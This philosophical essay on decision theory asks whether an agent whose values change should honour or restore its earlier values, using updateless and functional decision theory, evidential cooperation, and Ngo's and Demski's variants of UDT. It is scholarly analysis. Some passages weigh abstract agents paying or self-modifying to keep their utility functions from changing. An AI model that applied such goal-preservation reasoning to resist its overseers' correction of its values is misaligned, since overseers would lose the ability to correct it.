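The rule could also mean that each self returns to the values its predecessor woke up with. Tuesday then works for art and Wednesday works for joy. Joy receives 16 units, all from Wednesday. This is more than the 10 that Tuesday gets when nobody helps anyone, but partial honouring also gives joy 16. Moving from partial honouring to full restoration means that Tuesday gives up its other 7 units in the hope that Wednesday will do the same, and Wednesday's 7 units produce only 7 units of joy. Tuesday therefore breaks even if their choices are perfectly correlated and loses if the correlation is any weaker.

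Universal return looks better if an updateless self treats even its place in the week as uncertain, as it might if its prior includes weeks in which joy came first. Averaging the table over the three positions, serving one's own goal is worth 10, while universal return and honouring are each worth 14. Returning to past values would then be better than having no arrangement, but no better than honouring, and it would be worse than honouring if the first hours spent on a goal usually achieve more than the last.

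### A self that knows it is the last

Partial honouring depends on each self having a successor that will honour its goal in turn. In the table, Wednesday's goal, knowledge, gets only 7 units because Wednesday gives 3 away and there is no Thursday self to repay it. If Wednesday knows that it is the last self, it will keep all 10. Tuesday can foresee this and sees that Wednesday's position differs from its own. Tuesday's generosity is then no longer evidence that Wednesday will be generous, so Tuesday keeps its 10 as well. In a longer week, the same reasoning would lead each earlier self to keep its 10 too.

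Oesterheld finds the reverse of this problem in the donation ladder, where players help those after them and the difficulty starts with the first player. When players know their positions, the first player has no one before her who could give to her, so she keeps her $2. The second player expects this and keeps hers, and so on down the list. Oesterheld suggests that players far down the list might avoid this by not following the chain of reasoning at all. Player 42 keeps his money only because he thinks about what the 41 players before him will do. If he instead assumes that people in similar positions will choose as he does, he has a reason to give. It's hard to know how seriously to take this suggestion, since it makes cooperation depend on players not thinking the problem through.

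The reason to honour past goals is less fragile when the creature doesn't know which day will be its last. If it has probability s of living another day, and its Wednesday self can help only if it exists, its Tuesday self should honour Monday's goals when s(p − q) is more than one third. If s is one half, p − q must be more than two thirds.

Even causal selves can honour the past when no self knows that it is the last, which suggests that Christiano ruled out ordinary coordination a little too quickly. Suppose each self can see what earlier selves did and follows the rule "honour your predecessor unless some earlier self failed to do so". If Tuesday's self neglects Monday's, Wednesday's self will see this and neglect Tuesday's. Tuesday's self loses 3 by honouring Monday's and gains 9 with probability s, so honouring is worthwhile whenever s is more than one third. Tuesday's self needs no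 theory of correlated choice for this, because its conduct causally affects what Wednesday's self does. The arrangement works only when selves help their predecessors. If each self helped its successor instead, the successor could reward it only by honouring its values, and help would no longer go only forward. A single lapse also ends the arrangement for good, and a rule under which nobody honours anybody is just as stable.

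### When Tuesday remembers what Monday did

The creature remembers Monday, so its Tuesday self knows whether its Monday self helped, although the example so far has assumed otherwise. A commenter on Christiano's essay pointed out that an ordinary evidential reasoner would lose its motive to be generous once it learned how helpful its Monday self had been. If the Monday self helped, the Tuesday self ends up with 16 units of joy by being generous and 19 by keeping everything. If the Monday self did not help, the figures are 7 and 10. Generosity yields 3 fewer units either way, and it is no longer evidence about anything the Tuesday self is unsure of.

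The commenter thought the motive could survive if Tuesday was uncertain whether Monday had been helpful, or if it cared enough about worlds that do not appear to be real, for example because it might be in a simulation. Christiano agreed that this kind of cooperation works only for UDT agents, or for agents who are unsure whether they exist only in someone's imagination. He added that a reader with no sympathy for UDT could delete the whole passage about correlation. He had included it only to answer in advance any UDT advocate who might call the creature unreasonable for working against itself.

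Oesterheld shows the same effect in a game played by postcard. Twenty people who reason alike each choose between adding $2 to every other player's winnings (cooperating) and adding $5 to their own (defecting). If all of them cooperate, each gets $38, and if all defect, each gets $5. One player writes down that she will cooperate and takes her card to the post office, where a clerk whose predictions are almost always right tells her that 18 of the other 19 players will defect. Her own choice now gives her no further information about theirs. She can expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects, so as an evidential reasoner she changes her card. Most of the others defect too, because the clerk tells everyone something similar.

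An updateless player cooperates anyway, because she follows the policy that looked best before the clerk spoke. On Tuesday, an updateless creature would likewise rank its policies as if it had not looked at its memories of Monday. With p at 0.8 and q at 0.2, generosity scores higher, 14.2 to 11.8, so the creature saves the frescoes even if it remembers that its Monday self did nothing for joy. This resembles paying in counterfactual mugging after losing the coin toss.

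However, the usual defence of such behaviour fits the creature poorly. Oesterheld argues for updatelessness from what the player would have precommitted to before the coin landed or the clerk spoke. He mentions other justifications but considers them more complicated and less well established. Tuesday began to care about joy only at midnight, when it already remembered what Monday had done, so no self that cared about joy could have made the commitment beforehand. Monday could have made a commitment on Tuesday's behalf, but it would have committed Tuesday to pursuing art.

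If some original creature had cared equally about all its later selves, it would have wanted each of them to help the others. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) illustrates this with a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. An agent has no causal reason to take the brand, but a common ancestor of several agents would want all of them to have it. Such brands don't exist, but agents who can precommit can reach the same result. Christiano's creature has no ancestor that cared about all its selves, because each self cares about a single project. Tuesday's self can still be updateless, but its reason for accepting UDT can't be what an earlier self with its values would have chosen.

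The objection from memory is weaker when Tuesday hopes for a reward from Wednesday. Wednesday has not acted yet, so an evidential Tuesday can still treat its own choice as evidence of what Wednesday will do. Memory may still weaken that evidence. Suppose Tuesday remembers two hundred earlier selves, nearly all of which honoured their predecessors. Tuesday may then be confident that Wednesday will do the same regardless of Tuesday's own choice, and p − q could fall below one third. But if all the selves reason in exactly the same way, a lapse by Tuesday would be strong evidence that Wednesday will lapse too. Which case applies depends on why the selves have been choosing alike.

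### Whether the selves run the same computation

All of these calculations assume the correlation. The copies that cooperate under Yudkowsky's theory have the same kind of goals. The creature has the same brain and decision method on Monday and Tuesday, but it applies that method to different goals each day.

The selves would gain nothing from the arrangement if their goals were the same. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) studies similar agents with different goals on a much larger scale. If the universe is vast, it probably contains distant agents who are similar enough to humans that human choices are evidence about theirs. Some of them have other goals, which makes gains from trade possible. The agents cannot communicate or enforce an agreement, so they face a collective prisoner's dilemma. The creature's selves on different days are in a similar position, since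 Tuesday's self cannot negotiate with Monday's.

Oesterheld argues that the decisions of agents with different values can still be correlated. Agents can use the same decision theory to pursue very different goals. He gives the example of twenty sadists playing a donation game in which the prizes are hours of torturing someone. If their decisions are sufficiently correlated, each does best by cooperating, just as players who want money do. He also notes that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik both take non-causal considerations seriously in decision theory but have significantly different values.

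On this view, the two selves need to match only in the part of the mind that settles the question at hand. Monday's self and Tuesday's self would probably make different choices when painting a picture or planning a party, but both can describe their situation without mentioning art or joy: *I can give up 3 units of what I want to provide 9 units of what another self wants, and it may face the same choice.* If the creature decides on the basis of that description, the difference in goals does not affect the answer.

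DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that humans and early AI systems can rely on this. He sketches a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the selves most likely to choose alike have the least to gain from trading with each other, and a change of values at midnight may weaken the correlation that is supposed to make the trade worthwhile.

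The creature is a favourable case for Oesterheld because only its goals change. Its decisions on different days are probably highly correlated if it reasons in the abstract way just described, but much less so if its goals shape how it thinks. On a Monday when it loves art, it might decide by asking which action is more beautiful and never set up the calculation. Christiano stipulates that the creature rationally pursues its goals, which makes abstract reasoning more likely but does not guarantee it.

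Oesterheld's argument is also stronger in its original setting, where he expects correlations with most distant agents to be weak but thinks there are an enormous number of them. If one person's cooperation makes each of a billion agents only 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, she can expect 10 million more cooperators. The creature's Tuesday self has only one Monday self and one Wednesday self to deal with. If its cooperation makes the Wednesday self 1 per cent more likely to cooperate, it gives up 3 units of joy for an expected gain of 0.09. Oesterheld thinks the conditions for this sort of cooperation usually do not hold between people on Earth, partly because they have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. This is especially true of past selves, because people remember them.

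### Mixing values before they change

A creature that can foresee a change in its values can also arrange a compromise in advance. Christiano says in replies to commenters that he is unsure whether an agent should modify itself to prevent value change in general, unless it would have to give up very little to do so. But if its preferences are about to turn at random into either A or B, he thinks it is relatively clear that it should give something up to have them turn into an appropriately weighted mixture of A and B instead.

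Suppose, with the earlier numbers, that a coin toss at midnight decides whether the creature will love art or joy tomorrow, and that this evening it cares equally about both. If it does nothing, tomorrow's self will spend all 10 units on one goal, so the expected yield is 5 units of each. If it ensures that tomorrow's self will care about both equally, that self will spend 3 units on the goal that loses the toss, for a yield of 9, and can spend the other 7 on the goal that wins. The expected yield of each goal is then 8, the average of 7 and 9. This evening's self would therefore give up as many as 6 of tomorrow's units to ensure that tomorrow's self cares about both equally.

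In this example the creature already values the mixture, so securing it is the same as preventing the change. Christiano calls this an unusually strong argument against letting such a change happen. He is thinking of a person whose present values already weigh the interests of her different possible future selves, as in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The argument supports preserving values, and it works only if the self before the change already cares about A and B. Monday, who cares only about art, would have no reason to give anything up for a mixture of joy and knowledge. Once the change had happened, Tuesday would have no reason to go back and adopt the mixture either.

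A commenter disagreed slightly about how much the mixture adds. The commenter argued that when a trade would benefit every possible future self, those selves are probably similar enough to achieve it through correlated decisions, if they follow evidential decision theory. In the commenter's view, fixing the values in advance would mainly affect which selves come to exist and transfer benefits from selves with good opportunities to help to selves who are easy to help, even when the helpers lose overall. The commenter still thought this seemed fine and good, but regarded mutual gains as a small part of the benefit.

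This reply works best if the possible selves all exist somewhere, as they would if the creature were copied, but it seems too optimistic for a single coin toss. Once the coin has landed on art, an evidential self knows that the joy-loving version will never exist to return the favour, so it spends all 10 units on art. As with the objection from memory, only an updateless self, or one that still cares about how things might have gone, would carry out the trade without having its values fixed first.

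Oesterheld offers a more general account of what a compromise between different values should look like. He supposes that if every party likes one prospect at least as much as another, the compromise should too. A theorem due to the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the compromise maximises a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. For the three selves it would be

u* = a × (art) + j × (joy) + k × (knowledge),

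where a, j and k are weights of zero or more. The theorem does not fix the weights, and it even permits a compromise that counts only one party. Oesterheld argues for impartial ones. If each self favoured its own goal even slightly, it would turn down chances to give another self a little more than the cost to itself, and all of them would lose the gains from many such exchanges.

It is hard to say which weights are impartial, because a utility function has no natural scale. Multiplying all of Monday's utilities by 100 would not change Monday's behaviour, but it would make art dominate the sum. The formula still gives some idea of how far a compromise could move Tuesday toward its past. Tuesday should save the frescoes if 9a is more than 3j, that is, if art has more than a third of the weight of joy. It should spend its remaining 7 units on art only if art has more weight than joy. An impartial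 compromise would not favour art over joy merely because Monday came first, and Tuesday would have as much reason to help with Wednesday's goal as with Monday's.

One commenter gave a different reason for respecting preferences by default. If the selves really are distinct agents, the commenter wrote, preventing a future self from having other values looks a lot like brainwashing someone into agreement. Christiano largely agreed that such a creature should respect its predecessors' and successors' values as it respects those of other agents, and thought that similarity between the selves strengthens the case somewhat. He was inclined to be generous about the kinds of value drift that have occurred over past millennia, because "we could have been in their place", but cautious about sufficiently novel kinds of change. He did not think an agent would particularly want to undo changes to its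 values that had already happened.

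## A made agent whose maker predicted its loyalty

In the trades between Monday and Tuesday, each self treated its own choice as evidence about another self's choice. A later self might also have a reason to serve an earlier self if the earlier self had acted on a prediction of what the later self would do. The usual model is Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which nobody's values change.

A hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to the city only if he expects her to pay him $1,000 on arrival. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares value the rescue at $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city she is safe whatever she does, so a causal agent would keep the money. In the desert such an agent would promise to pay, but the driver would see through the promise and leave her there. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the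 later relative of TDT that Schwarz criticises, her decision also determines the driver's prediction, so she pays.

The driver doesn't have to be very accurate for paying to be the better choice. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) counts being left in the desert as a loss of $1,000,000 and gives the driver a 70 per cent chance of recognising someone who will pay. The expected value of paying is then 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700. If the driver also recognises 70 per cent of those who will refuse, the expected value of refusing is −$700,000.

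Yudkowsky and Soares argue that paying the driver is equivalent to taking one box when both boxes are transparent. They suggest that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes, because refusing to pay also betrays someone who saved the agent's life. The argument from prediction is separate from that moral consideration and would apply equally to a driver who deserved no gratitude.

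The hitchhiker wants the same things in the city as she did in the desert, so the example leaves open what she should do if the ride changed her values.

### A world of cosmic rays

A commenter on *A funny argument for traditional morality* linked to a scenario in which the values do change. Cosmic rays home in on the part of agents' brains that contains the utility function. Shielding works but is expensive. Before buying it, an agent considers whether a version of itself that had just been hit would stay loyal, meaning that it would still give some weight to maximising the old utility function alongside the new one. If so, the agent may not need the shielding. An agent that has just been hit stays loyal because it can see that disloyalty would have made it less likely to exist, since its predecessor would have bought the shielding.

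An example with illustrative numbers, which don't come from the thread, shows how much loyalty this argument can support. Suppose the new agent controls 100 units of resources. Its predecessor, called the "maker" because its decision brings the new agent about, goes without shielding only if it predicts that the new agent will spend 40 units on the old values. The prediction is right with probability r. An agent that would spend the 40 units comes to exist with probability r and keeps 60, so spending them is worth 60r by its own values. An agent that would refuse exists only if the maker predicts wrongly, but it keeps all 100 units, so refusing is worth 100(1 − r). Spending the 40 units is better when r is more than 0.625.

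If the maker demands d units, r must be more than 100/(200 − d):

| Units demanded | Units kept by an agent that pays | Accuracy above which paying is better |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 0.526 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.625 |
| 70 | 30 | 0.769 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 0 | None |

The last row corresponds to restoration, where the new agent gains nothing, by its own standards, from having come into existence. Even a perfect prediction would only make it indifferent between complying and refusing, and if the prediction were less reliable, it should refuse. The commenter's scenario requires only honouring, since the old utility function keeps just some of the weight.

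### Mixed strategies

One reply in the thread said the scenario looked like a game with a mixed-strategy equilibrium, in which players randomise, rather than one that produces unconditional loyalty. The commenter admitted to not fully understanding the scenario and did not work out the game.

Suppose shielding uses up 70 of the 100 units, which leaves 30 for the old values. The maker should skip shielding if it expects the new agent to give the old values more than 30 units. An agent that gives 40 units four times in five gives 32 and keeps 68 on average. If the maker can foresee this probability, it has no reason to insist that the agent give every time. Always giving 31 units would also be enough. The reply was therefore right that the argument does not require unconditional loyalty.

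Without prediction, even this partial loyalty disappears. Once the new agent exists, it always keeps more for its own goals by paying nothing. A maker that understands this but cannot tell one successor from another will buy the shielding, and in equilibrium the new agent is never loyal. Its reason to randomise therefore depends on the maker's foresight as much as its reason to pay every time did.

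### Does an agent gain by having existed?

Another commenter objected that the scenario assumes the new agent prefers to have existed, and doubted that people ordinarily have this preference. The reply was that the scenario concerned generic game-theoretic agents. Other things being equal, such an agent prefers to exist because the world then contains someone who shares its utility function and acts on it. The objector seems to have accepted this.

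This answer also explains why the calculation counts only units of resources. An agent that wants joy in the world gains 60 units' worth of joy by existing on the maker's terms, whether or not it enjoys being alive. It would gain less if plenty of other agents were already creating joy.

A preference for being alive would give a person little reason to reward her past self for allowing a change of values, because she would usually have been alive without the change. If the accountant had stayed interested in firefighting and never become interested in accountancy, she would still have existed, with the same body and childhood. Being glad to be alive therefore gives her no reason to reward the child for letting her interests change.

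The two can differ when a maker creates a whole new being. Suppose an agent values its own existence at 100 units, on top of whatever it achieves. Giving up all its resources is then worth 100r and refusing is worth 200(1 − r), so it should give up everything if r is more than two thirds. Such an agent could have a reason to serve its maker's values completely, if it would still count as the same agent afterwards. This argument doesn't apply to the accountant, because her existence was never at stake.

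Putting a high value on existence can also lead an agent into a bad life. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a significant chance that the man would not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents fare much worse here than agents who follow causal decision theory. The case depends on father and son sharing a decision procedure. There is no bargain between them, since the father need not have predicted anything and gains nothing from his son's sacrifice. The case still shows how much an agent might give up for an existence it already has.

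### The agent already exists

HonoreDB's early 2011 LessWrong post *You're in Newcomb's Box* raises this difficulty. A player may take one or both of two boxes, each containing $100. Before she chooses, she learns that a god called Prometheus created only people he predicted would take just Box B. His predictions were very good but not perfect. Taking both boxes would gain her an extra $100, and she would not vanish for doing so. But if she would take only one box in Newcomb's problem even when she could see the million dollars in it, the same reasoning seems to favor taking only Box B here.

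Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential agent in the game with transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, because seeing the contents would lead her to choose in a way that leaves her poorer. An agent made by Prometheus has no similar way out, because she cannot avoid knowing that she exists.

Armstrong (2017), in *Acausal trade*, argues that this matters. A causal agent can profit by changing its decision theory before it faces Newcomb's problem, but no agent can do this before it exists. Armstrong imagines Omega telling an agent that someone with radically different values had an even chance of being born in its place. In his view the agent has no profit motive for serving those other values, because "Never-existence insurance always arrives too late." The hitchhiker could resolve to pay while she was still in the desert and wanted to be rescued, but an agent that a ray has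 just hit, like Tuesday, had no earlier moment in which to make such a resolution.

Armstrong's argument is strongest against an agent that has not yet adopted an updateless theory. In the cosmic-ray world, only the utility function changes, so the new agent may inherit an updateless way of deciding from its maker. It would then pay without first needing a reason to become updateless. The maker would want to pass on this way of deciding, because the old values get 40 units if the successor pays and only 30 if the maker buys shielding. This explains why a maker might produce a loyal agent, but someone who rejects updatelessness can still deny that the agent has a good reason to be loyal.

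Armstrong allows some exceptions. The deal might be worth keeping if a large network of agents enforced it, or if worlds in which the agent never existed were real and it cared about them. It might also be worth keeping if the maker predicts by running a simulation and the agent can't tell whether it is in one. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is simulated, and cares about joy in the real world whoever creates it. If it is simulated, keeping the deal brings about a real agent that creates 60 units of joy, assuming that agent keeps the deal too. If it is real, keeping the deal reduces joy by 40 units. The expected gain is 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 units, so even a causal agent would keep the deal.

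### Repaying Monday for its preparations

In Christiano's version, Tuesday's self comes to exist at midnight whatever Monday's self does, but how well prepared it is depends on what Monday's self predicts it will do. He suggests that if Monday's self can predict well enough, Tuesday's self does best by at least compensating Monday's self for the preparations it made.

Using the creature's earlier numbers, suppose Monday spends 3 units on preparations that give Tuesday 9 more units of joy, but only if it expects Tuesday to spend 3 units saving the frescoes in return. If Tuesday would repay, Tuesday ends up with 16 units of joy when Monday predicts correctly and 10 when Monday predicts wrongly and withholds help. If Tuesday would never repay, it gets 10 when Monday predicts correctly and 19 when Monday predicts wrongly and helps. If r is the probability that Monday predicts correctly, repaying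 is the better policy when 16r + 10(1 − r) > 10r + 19(1 − r), or r > 0.6.

This bargain supports restoration even less than the one about cosmic rays, because Tuesday would again give up 10 units for help worth 9. As with the correlation argument, Tuesday must also be updateless to repay.

### What a past self could foresee

People can often predict their own behaviour with more than 62.5 per cent accuracy, but accuracy alone does not give them a reason to be loyal to their past values. Suppose a young doctor is considering a move into hospital management. She knows that four fifths of the doctors who make this move continue to volunteer at a free clinic, so she predicts that she will too. Such forecasts are right 80 per cent of the time, but she would have made the same one if she had been among the fifth who stop, so her later self loses nothing by stopping.

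The forecast has to distinguish a loyal successor from a disloyal one. Let s be the probability that the earlier self helps a successor who would pay, and t the probability that it helps one who would refuse. With a demand of 40 units, paying is better only when 60s > 100t, so the earlier self must be more than 5/3 times as likely to help a loyal successor as a disloyal one. For the doctor who relies on the general figure, s and t are equal, so this condition is not met.

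They are probably also equal for the child who became an accountant. She learned arithmetic because she was at school, and presumably would have done so even if she had foreseen her career. She may have had no practical way to keep her interest in firefighting alive, and she probably didn't decide whether to try by asking how the accountant she might become would treat her wishes.

HonoreDB's post prompted a similar objection. The post extends the Prometheus story to natural selection, which "creates" people whose ancestors had children, and challenges readers to refute the conclusion that they should try to have many descendants. Several commenters replied that evolution has no foresight and does not model anyone's choices. One compared the proposed deal to trading with your past self from before you had heard of such trades. The commenter likened this to thinking of a great product and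 finding that no shop sells it because nobody else has had the idea, even though both sides would have gained.

An adult who knows the argument could do better than the child. The doctor might turn down the management job unless she expected her later self, who will care more about budgets than patients, to keep volunteering at the clinic one evening a week. She could base that forecast on how she treated old commitments after her values changed in the past, which would be better evidence than her present enthusiasm. If she took the job on that basis, and her later self accepts updateless reasoning, her later self would have a reason to keep volunteering. She would not have a reason to become the doctor she used to be, because she would then lose everything that made the move worthwhile by her new values.

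The doctor might also find it easier to shape her later self's values than to predict her choices. Similarly, Schwarz points out that a designer who wants agents to resist blackmail or cooperate with their twins could give them pride or concern for others instead of a new decision theory. If the doctor forms friendships at the clinic that are likely to survive the move, her later self may go there because she wants to. This partial form of preservation would work even if her later self were a causal decision theorist.

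## An agent asked to serve the preferences it had before

The doctor and the agent hit by a cosmic ray both used their present values to decide how loyal to be. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned whether an updateless agent is entitled to do that. Under UDT, the agent chooses its policy from an earlier state of knowledge but looks for the policy that best serves its *current* utility function. Ngo found this suspicious because it is unclear how an agent that goes back so far that it no longer knows who or where it is could still know what it cares about.

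He had in mind UDT2, a version of the theory for agents with limited time to think. An agent with state of knowledge Y and utility function U goes back to an earlier state of knowledge X and spends a short time looking for the policy P that scores best by U, given what it expected at X. Then it does whatever P prescribes for Y. The searching agent, which Ngo calls the "non-updated agent", knows less than the present one but has the same values. The accountant, for instance, would work out how best to advance a career in accountancy using only what she knew at ten.

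### Three ways to let the utility function vary

Ngo's first proposal was to make the utility function an input to the policy. P(Y) becomes P(Y, U), with separate instructions for an adult who loves accountancy and an adult who still wants to fight fires. The non-updated agent must then find the policy that does best across all the utility functions it might come to have. This requires adding up the satisfactions of agents who want different things, and there is no standard way to do that.

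Ngo's second proposal was that the non-updated agent should also choose a rule for learning values, V, which takes a state of knowledge and returns a utility function. V would put the possible utility functions on a common scale. The agent would then look for a P and V such that following P scores well by the values V returns. He withdrew this almost at once without saying what was wrong with it. One fault is that the agent judges V by V's own values, so it can choose a rule that gives every outcome the top score, which leaves it no reason to prefer one action to another.

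The third proposal uses an outside standard: an earlier set of the agent's preferences, U′, which includes preferences about how its values should develop. The agent goes back to U′ and to an earlier state of knowledge, then chooses P and V to do as well as possible by U′. If V returns something other than the agent's present utility function, the theory requires the agent to change its values. Ngo admitted that this seems "kinda wacky", but asked whether it is any stranger than an earlier self telling the agent to change its policy. After all, the agent got its present values from some process.

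What the third proposal would tell the accountant depends on how the child felt about changing. Suppose that at ten she scores a career in firefighting at 10 and any other career at 0, and adds w if her adult wishes grow out of her own experience. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that experience will leave her wanting to fight fires. She can compare two rules:

- Keep the present wish whatever happens: 10.
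- Want whatever experience leads her to want: 0.3 × 10 + w = 3 + w.

If w is 8, the second rule scores 11 and the child endorses the accountant in advance, even though she hopes never to become one. If w is 5, the second rule scores only 8, and under the theory the accountant should become someone who wants to fight fires. The rule could also depend on what caused the change. A child who trusted experience but feared manipulation might accept a change from a summer job in an accounts office and reverse one from hypnosis.

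This version of UDT can recommend restoration, which none of the bargains with Monday or the maker did, but it does so by stipulating that U′ ranks the policies. The 2011 argument required a reason to go from keeping earlier plans to keeping earlier values, and Ngo's third proposal builds that step into the theory without justifying it. Ngo said that the change brings UDT closer to an ethical theory. He added that he had not thought about the subject very much and had mainly become suspicious of the whole picture of going back to a non-updated agent and letting it make commitments.

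Even if U′ governs the choice, the child might be satisfied if the accountant only honoured the child's preferences. P could then imply that the accountant should join the fire service while still preferring accounting, and V would add nothing. Ngo expected P and V to be inseparable in practice, which seems plausible for people, who are bad at spending decades on work they don't care about.

The child also has a stake in the choice of V. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong 2015) describes an agent that learns values as a series of agents, each of which uses new information to determine the values of its successors. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent's existing values affect what it will learn. A child who chooses V by her own preferences will tend to choose a rule that leads back to them, so it is weak evidence for restoration that V recommends it.

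### Paperclips and lollipops

One commenter objected that an agent uncertain about its values would lose out to possibilities in which it cared about things that are easy to produce. Ngo thought this was acceptable, and gave an example with two worlds. In the lollipop world, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, while in the paperclip world the reverse is true. A paperclip maximizer finds itself in the lollipop world. A lollipop maximizer tells it that, before knowing which world they were in, it committed to handing over all its resources in the paperclip world, provided that paperclip maximizers would do the same in the lollipop world. It now asks the paperclip maximizer to hand over its resources.

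Suppose each maximizer has one unit of resources, which is worth 10 to it where its product is easy to make and 1 where it is hard, and that the two worlds were equally likely. The paperclip maximizer's two policies have these expected values:

- Keep its resources in both worlds: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.
- Trade: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10.

The lollipop maximizer's figures are the same. Under UDT, the paperclip maximizer should therefore give up its unit, even though it now knows that it is in the lollipop world and will get nothing in return.

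In the earlier bargains, an agent never gained by giving up everything. Here it does, because the updateless agent counts a possible world in which it receives everything. This is the fullest form of honouring, but the paperclip maximizer still doesn't come to value lollipops. It gives up paperclips for lollipops because of the paperclips it would have had in the other world, and wanting lollipops would not improve the deal.

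Nobody's values change in this example, so it supports Ngo's proposal only by analogy. A case closer to the accountant's would put both maximizers into one life. Tonight one coin will decide whether a woman comes to love paperclips or lollipops, and another will decide which is easy to make. She will have one unit to spend, which makes 10 of the easier product or 1 of the other. Her expected yield is 5.5 if she always makes what she then wants and 10 if she always makes the easier product. But the 10 includes lollipops made when she loves paperclips. If each product matters only when she wants it, always making the easier one is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, and she does better to follow her new wishes. Whether she has reason, from her earlier point of view, to sacrifice any of those wishes depends on whether each product also matters in the cases where she doesn't want it.

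### Values that reach into other possibilities

Demski (2025) works through the same difference in *Geometric UDT*. A superintelligent machine has to serve human values, but its designers know only that people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability. The machine will be able to tell which within three seconds of being switched on. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Demski calls values "nosy neighbors" if they also concern what happens in worlds where people value something else. The table gives the expected value of each policy when neither value is nosy and when both are.

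| Policy | Neither value is nosy | Both values are nosy |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever people turn out not to value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, a machine that follows UDT finds out what people value and provides it, but in the second it makes rainbows even after learning that people want puppies.

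The child's wish to become a firefighter was probably not nosy. She wanted a certain life for herself, and may not have minded doing something else if she grew up wanting something else. Moral values are more often nosy. Someone who hates torture does not usually think it would be fine in a world where she had grown up approving of it. A policy chosen before the agent knew which values it would have might therefore require it to serve a moral value it no longer holds, but not to pursue a career it no longer wants.

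This gives some support to the believer's case for inherited morals, but not because those morals came first. His current values may be just as nosy, and someone choosing a policy in ignorance would weigh both sets. In Demski's example, rainbows win because they score 100 and puppies score 90, regardless of which anyone valued first.

### Comparing the scores

The figures of 100 and 90 need a justification that UDT does not provide. Neither value has a natural scale, any more than Monday's love of art did. If a universe of puppies scores 180 instead of 90, and both values are nosy, then always making puppies scores 180, always making rainbows scores 100, and following what people value scores 140. This change of units reverses the machine's decision, so that it now makes puppies whatever it learns.

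The units don't matter when neither value is nosy. Doubling the score for puppies changes the figures in the first column, but the best policy is still to make what people value. Each possible self then serves its own values, so the two values don't have to be weighed against each other. The earlier standpoint can require an agent to sacrifice its present values only where the policy trades one set of values against another, and making that trade requires the missing scale.

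The paperclip and lollipop trade partly avoids the problem, because each side gains by its own standard, but many other trades do too. If the paperclip maximizer hands over its whole unit in the lollipop world, and the lollipop maximizer hands over a fraction x of its unit in the paperclip world, the paperclip maximizer expects 5 + 5x and the lollipop maximizer expects 10.5 − 0.5x. Both figures exceed 5.5 whenever x is more than one tenth. UDT gives no reason to choose the even swap over a deal at x = 0.5, where the paperclip maximizer expects 7.5 and the lollipop maximizer expects 10.25.

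Demski answers by treating the possible values as parties to a negotiation and using a rule from the mathematician John Nash. A party's gain is how much more it gets from a deal than it would get without an agreement, and the rule picks the deal with the largest product of gains. In the trade, the even swap gives each side a gain of 4.5, for a product of 20.25. The deal at x = 0.5 gives gains of 2 and 4.75, for a product of 9.5, so the rule picks the even swap. Doubling one party's utilities doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged, so the parties' utilities don't need a common scale. Demski says the choice of this rule over others is mostly habit.

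The default when there is no agreement matters more for the question of returning to past values. Demski proposes that the agent should then do what an ordinary agent would do after updating on everything it has learned. In the nosy version of the puppy case, this means making what people turn out to value. Any further rainbows would mean fewer puppies, so the parties can't both gain, and the machine keeps to that policy. Applied to a changing person, the rule would similarly protect her present values. She would serve her old values only as part of an exchange that, judged in advance, also benefited her present ones.

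The rule fails if two possible values are exact opposites, since anything that helps one harms the other. An improvement that leaves both unaffected gives each a gain of zero, so the whole product is zero, the same as with no agreement. Demski acknowledges the problem. It would arise for a man who once campaigned to ban hunting and now campaigns just as hard to protect it, if both values were included in the negotiation along with his others.

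A commenter on *Geometric UDT* thought no repair was needed. If both values really are nosy, both apply whichever world turns out to be actual, so the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that this is right if "half puppies, half rainbows" describes what people want. If it describes their uncertainty about what they truly want, a machine that makes only rainbows risks an avoidable catastrophe. The reply depends on people having true values to be uncertain about. The accountant could use it if she thought one of her two careers was what she had really wanted all along. She couldn't use it if her wishes have simply changed, because neither the old wishes nor the new ones are a mistaken guess about the other.

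### A fault, an observation or a change

Another commenter defended the older theory against Ngo's question. When Dai and others developed UDT, they assumed that an agent's preference is fixed and separate from its knowledge. On this view, returning to an earlier state of knowledge is a way to preserve the preference the agent had then. If the "current" utility function differs from that preference, the difference is a bug, and the current function plays no part in the decision. Ngo replied that he had seen UDT discussed as a way to undo updates to beliefs, and that he wanted to move away from the idea that agents have their utility function from the start. He agreed that older texts should be read with that idea in mind.

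The classical view gives the accountant no reason to go back to her old values, even though it treats her love of accountancy as a malfunction, like a calculator giving 57 for 7 × 8. The theory does not cover agents whose values have really changed, as hers have.

The commenter who raised the objection about easy things preferred to treat a change of values as a kind of learning. On this view, the agent has one fixed goal, to maximise a quantity U that it cannot see directly. Dogs or apples matter only because they might produce U, and the agent could discover that one produces more than the other. UDT then needs no change, because information about U is one more observation. Ngo objected that no such observation exists, because something has to turn experience into conclusions about U. He used V for this. The commenter accepted the point but thought it changed little, because once someone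 has chosen V, UDT can treat V's output as an observation.

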